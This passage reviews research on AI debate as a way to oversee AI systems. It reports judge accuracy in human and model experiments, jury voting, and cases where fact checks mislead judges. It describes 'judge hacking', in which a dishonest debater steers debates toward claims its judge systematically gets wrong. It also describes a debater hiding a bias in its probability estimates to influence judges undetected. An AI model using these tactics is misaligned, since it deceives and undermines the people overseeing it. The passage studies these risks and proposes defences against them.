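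These are worst cases that the researchers constructed, and nobody knows how closely real debates resemble them. In such cases, if the judge keeps making mistakes at the same rate, the debaters' error rate can stay several times higher than the judge's, no matter how many more debates they play in training.

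## Whether judges can tell which of two answers is better

Extra search helps a debater win only if the judge notices that its answer is better. Most debate experiments make the difference easier to notice than it would be in practice, because they set a right answer against a wrong one. On a best-answer question, both answers may be sound, or both may have serious flaws. Barnes and colleagues changed the judge's task from deciding what is true to deciding which answer is better, but in their physics debates one of the two answers was still right.

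### Two bad answers or two good ones

A judge who picks the better of two answers has found the truth if one is right and the other is wrong, but if both are flawed, the judge learns only which is less bad. One debater still has to win, and it gets the same reward for beating a terrible plan with a poor one as for beating a good plan with an excellent one.

Julian Michael said in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that researchers had done little to find out how a judge should choose between two wrong answers so that training pushes the model in the right direction. Suppose the right answer to a calculation is 1,000. Alice uses the right method but makes a mistake in the last line and gets 1,300. Bob guesses and says 1,010. If the judge rewards Bob for being closer, the model learns to guess, but rewarding Alice for her method means picking the less accurate answer.

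Research plans raise the same difficulty. Alice might propose an experiment on an important question but forget a control group, while Bob proposes a flawless experiment whose result nobody needs. A judge who counts faults will pick Bob's plan, and over many debates the model will learn to propose plans that are hard to criticise. Alice would win if the judge instead asked which plan would be more valuable once its faults were fixed. Michael expected researchers to solve the problem, but thought it might take a lot more human judging and compute.

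With two good answers, a wrong verdict usually costs less. Suppose a judge scores each answer's quality out of 100, with random errors that typically amount to about 10 points (a standard deviation of 10), and picks the answer with the higher score:

| Real difference in quality | Judge picks the better answer | Average quality lost through wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 98% | 0.5 points |
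| 10 points | 76% | 2.4 points |
| 2 points | 56% | 0.9 points |

The judge picks the worse answer most often when the two are nearly equal in quality, but the expected loss in quality is largest when they differ by a moderate amount.

A judge like this could still make a budget swap misleading. In the earlier example where candidates' scores ranged from 0 to 100, a judge who always recognised the better answer would prefer the best of 100 candidates to the best of 10 in 91% of cases, but this judge would do so in only about 70%. With budgets of 100 and 1,000 candidates, this judge would prefer the larger search's answer barely more than half the time. A developer who didn't realise that the judge was missing improvements might wrongly conclude that further search had stopped finding better answers.

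Judges' random errors also tend to cancel out over many rounds of training, but a consistent preference for confident or polished writing doesn't. The closer two answers are in quality, the more often such a preference determines the verdict. Training could therefore reward style more and more as debaters get better at finding good answers.

### Questions with no agreed right answer

Sometimes two answers differ because people want different things. Carro and colleagues used subjective questions in an earlier study, *AI Debaters Are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). Experimenters can't measure a judge's accuracy on such questions, but they can compare how persuasive a model is when it argues for and against its own view. The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed.

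This is mildly encouraging for best-answer questions, because it means a verdict is some evidence of which answer the debaters consider better. But two copies of a model are likely to share the same mistaken beliefs.

The 2025 study also found that when debaters take turns, the judge can be biased towards whoever speaks second. In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues therefore had both debaters write at the same time and showed the arguments in both orders.

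Michael raised the more basic problem that the judge may not know what the person asking wants. Someone who asks for a warm holiday may really want a restful one. A judge who sees only the request can reward a debater for following it, but not for giving the person what they had in mind. People can also be wrong about what they want.

Michael suggested an experiment called specification sandwiching. It starts with someone who has only a rough idea of what they want. An AI system helps them think it through and state it better. Researchers then use a method such as debate to train another system to follow the improved request. The experiment succeeds if the person looks back and agrees that the new request is better. Michael acknowledged that an AI system could manipulate someone into agreeing, so researchers would first have to work out when to trust such approval.

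### How well people judge debates about unfamiliar science

For their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. They wrote ten pairs of statements about each development, each pair with one true statement and one false. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements, each writing three arguments of at most 100 words.

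The researchers recruited 507 people online. Each chose the statement they thought was true, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read one debate and chose again. In the consultancy version, they questioned a consultant instead of reading a debate. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

| What participants did | Right before | Right after |
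|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Only the change in the first row was statistically significant. In that row, 38 of the 92 people were right before the debate and 53 were right afterwards. The debate group started well below the 50% that guessing would give, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group. Its final result was also not far above guessing. If all 92 people had tossed coins, there would be about a 9% chance of at least 53 being right. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate moved people towards the right answer than that it enabled them to recognise the truth. The final result was also far below the 90% that Barnes and colleagues had wanted.

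The related question tested whether people had learned something about the topic as a whole. After a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, for instance, a participant might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. On best-answer questions, this kind of learning might help a judge assess a third answer that neither debater had offered. Carro and colleagues think the benefit carried over, because people did about as well on the related question as on the one they had read about. With so few participants, though, the real difference could have been more than 13 percentage points in either direction.

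More confident participants were right more often. Among people who had read a debate, including those who went on to discuss it in groups, 61.3% were right. Among the 27.6% of them who rated their confidence at 85 or more, 75% were right. A developer could therefore reduce errors by acting only on confident verdicts and sending the rest for further investigation, although one in four confident verdicts would still be wrong. Consultancy made people more confident but not more accurate.

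### Why model judges gained less

The same debates produced mixed results when AI models judged them. These are the accuracies of five commercial models before and after they read a debate:

| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |

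Only GPT-5.2's improvement was statistically significant. Three small open models did worse after reading the debates, and Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the same as guessing.

Carro and colleagues also instructed some judges to hold a true or false belief about the general topic. Debate tended to push Claude Sonnet 4 further towards its starting belief. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when the belief was true and fell from 13% to 8% when it was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 4% to 20%. But the judges had instructions both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if they saw strong enough reasons. A judge that stuck to its false belief may have given more weight to the first instruction.

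The most likely reason for the small gains is that the models had already learned most of the relevant facts in training. Debate may help most when it provides information the judge lacks. This matters for best-answer questions because a judge has more to learn from debaters about a new research plan than about the history of supersonic aircraft, which it may already know. The idea also fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that, in programming and visual puzzles, debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions.

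Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate helps only when the gap in ability between debater and judge is neither too small nor too large. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to the debaters to learn from them, while the small open models may have been too weak to assess their arguments. Human judges don't fit this pattern neatly, since they benefited from debate even though their gap was presumably the largest. The experiment didn't vary the gap separately from the other differences between judges.

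Debate has also shown little benefit on tasks other than answering factual questions. Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) reported in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* that it gave little or no advantage over a lone judge in reviewing AI safety research for hidden sabotage.

### Whether several judges do better than one

If judges make different mistakes, a group can be more reliable than any one member. Carro and colleagues tested this by combining the verdicts of people who had read the same kind of debate. A simple majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. A vote that gave more weight to confident people was right 45.8% of the time before the debates and 65.3% afterwards, the best result for human judges in the study.

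Discussing a debate didn't make participants more accurate. Groups of two to four talked for three to ten minutes with a coordinator who took no side. Their accuracy was 63.0% after reading the debate and 62.2% after the discussion. In another version, one person discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite statements. Accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

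Experiments with panels of AI judges showed one reason why discussion can fail. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who disagreed with the other two changed its answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, these figures were 54% and 5%, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44% during the discussion. Most of this drop came from panels in which two judges had received the true belief and one the false belief. Their accuracy fell from 93% to 82%.

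The judges also gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. In the three-copy panels without a consensus rule, a lone judge with the true belief switched to the wrong answer 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the false belief switched to the right answer 18% of the time. These discussions didn't support the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judges weren't trained debaters, and those with false beliefs may have followed their instructions more stubbornly.

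Panels of different models did better than panels of copies of one model. With seven judges, discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58% to 64% but slightly lowered the accuracy of the single-model panels. Carro and colleagues also gave the judges in mixed panels different personal backgrounds to imitate, so they can't tell whether the models or the backgrounds made the difference. The difference in accuracy between panels of seven and panels of three was not statistically significant.

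### When a few fact checks make a judge worse

A judge who can't assess a whole argument might at least check some of the facts. In 2026, one researcher tested this with descriptions of three imaginary continents and 106 questions about them, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. One question was whether a blockade had made a state economically stronger or weaker compared with its rival. The blockade had cut the state off from tin and forced it into expensive iron smelting, but also cost the rival 60% of its toll revenue. Both debaters could cite true facts, so the judge had to weigh them, much as it would on a best-answer question.

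Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and debated. The judge hadn't read it, but could ask another copy of the same model whether the text supported a particular claim. The researcher used a large judge with 70 billion parameters, the same size as the debaters, and a small one with 8 billion. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won:

| Checks allowed | Large judge | Small judge | Debates per judge |
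|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% | 318 |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% | 318 |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% | 318 |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% | 318 |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested | 39 |

A single check increased the large judge's mistakes from 6 to 28. The small judge's mistakes rose from 59 to 68, which could easily be chance. The large judge's perfect score with 20 checks isn't strong evidence that many checks are better than none, because at its error rate without checks, it would have made less than one mistake in 39 debates.

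About 60% of the large judge's new mistakes happened because the judge checked a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater and the checking model answered that it was false. In one case, the judge checked whether the text said a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't mention whether anyone had disputed it. The checking model answered no, when it should have answered that the text didn't address the question.

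About 80% of the small judge's new mistakes had a different cause. The judge confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, then wrongly concluded that the debater's whole argument was better. For example, a judge comparing two dams can confirm that one is cheaper without learning whether the difference in cost should decide the choice. A more careful checking model would prevent many of the large judge's errors, but not these.

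The judge in this experiment chose what to check, whereas in doubly-efficient debate the opponent chooses, and a single wrong step is enough to decide the result. So the experiment isn't evidence against that method, but it suggests that developers shouldn't assume a few fact checks can only help a judge.

### Mistakes that a debater can aim for

All these experiments measure how often judges make mistakes on claims that someone other than a debater chose. A trained debater could look for claims that the judge is likely to get wrong. Voudouris, Witte and Akata call this judge hacking in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, the paper showed that a dishonest debater could win if the judge's errors are systematic.

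A judge might be right about 99% of simple claims but consistently misunderstand claims about compound interest. If the debate ended on a random claim, a liar would benefit from the judge's mistakes only 1% of the time. But a liar who knew about the weakness could build an argument that depended on compound interest and try to make every debate end on a claim about it.

Voudouris and colleagues suggest that diverse juries could reduce the risk. If each judge is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three judges and 87% with seven. If all seven make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time. Carro and colleagues saw something close to this in their panels of identical models, where larger panels preserved the majority's error.

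A diverse jury also makes it harder for a debater to find a false claim that will be believed. If a false claim has a 1% chance of fooling any one judge, it has about a 0.03% chance of fooling at least two of three independent judges. A debater that can predict how the judges will react and tries 100 claims in private has a 63% chance of finding one that fools a single judge, but only a 3% chance of finding one that fools the jury. With 10,000 claims, its chance of fooling the jury rises to 95%. A debater with enough compute could therefore cancel out the benefit of the jury, unless its opponent can steer the debate away from those claims.

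Voudouris and colleagues therefore stress how judges perform on the worst claims a debater can reach, while Carro and colleagues measured average performance in experiments where debaters defended assigned statements. Voudouris and colleagues also left open how to use jurors' confidence, whether jurors should talk to each other, and whether juries should mix people with AI models. The experiments with groups of judges begin to answer these questions.

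How much any such improvement can achieve depends partly on how hard it is to align AI systems far more capable than people. Irving, by then chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution, debated scalable oversight in August 2026 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky thought that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align such systems, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. A more reliable jury would not be enough if Yudkowsky is right, but it could still help a great deal if Irving is, provided it holds up against debaters that are trying to exploit it.

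### True statements that steer the judge

A debater can influence a judge without exploiting any mistake. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that there are often many honest ways to win. By choosing which true claims to make and how to frame and order them, the debater can pursue another aim while the judge still reaches the right verdict. For example, a debater defending the better of two dam designs might pick true arguments that also make the judge think well of a particular contractor.

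The paper analyses this in a version of doubly-efficient debate where Alice has to estimate the probability of each step's outcome and then draw the outcome at random according to her estimate. Nobody can estimate probabilities exactly, so the rules allow small errors. Alice can use these errors to convey something unrelated to the question. If a step is equally likely to go either way, she might put it at 50.1% to hint at one conclusion or 49.9% to hint at the opposite.

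No single estimate reveals Alice's bias, but if she did this for a million steps, someone who counted the outcomes could tell the direction of the bias about 98% of the time. The information grows in proportion to the number of steps and to the square of the bias, so a bias half as large would need four times as many steps to detect as reliably. Alice's chance of winning hardly changes as long as the bias is small. The analysis also suggests that more computing resources can widen the range of biases she can get away with.

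Under the proposed remedy, the opponent still challenges individual estimates, but also compares them with human judgments over many steps to look for a consistent bias. A bias too small to detect in one step can be detected over many, which is also why the hidden message works. Debaters whose estimates keep deviating from human judgments have less influence on the final result. The remedy gives the judge more work but doesn't change the debaters' work on each step.

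For best-answer questions, the judge's verdict may also be unreliable. When two dam designs are nearly equal, each debater can build an honest case, and the judge's choice may depend on whether cost or safety is mentioned first. The proposed check, which compares numerical estimates with human judgments, would not detect a debater who describes the cheaper dam's cost accurately but mentions it first and leaves the opponent too little space to explain why the other dam is safer.
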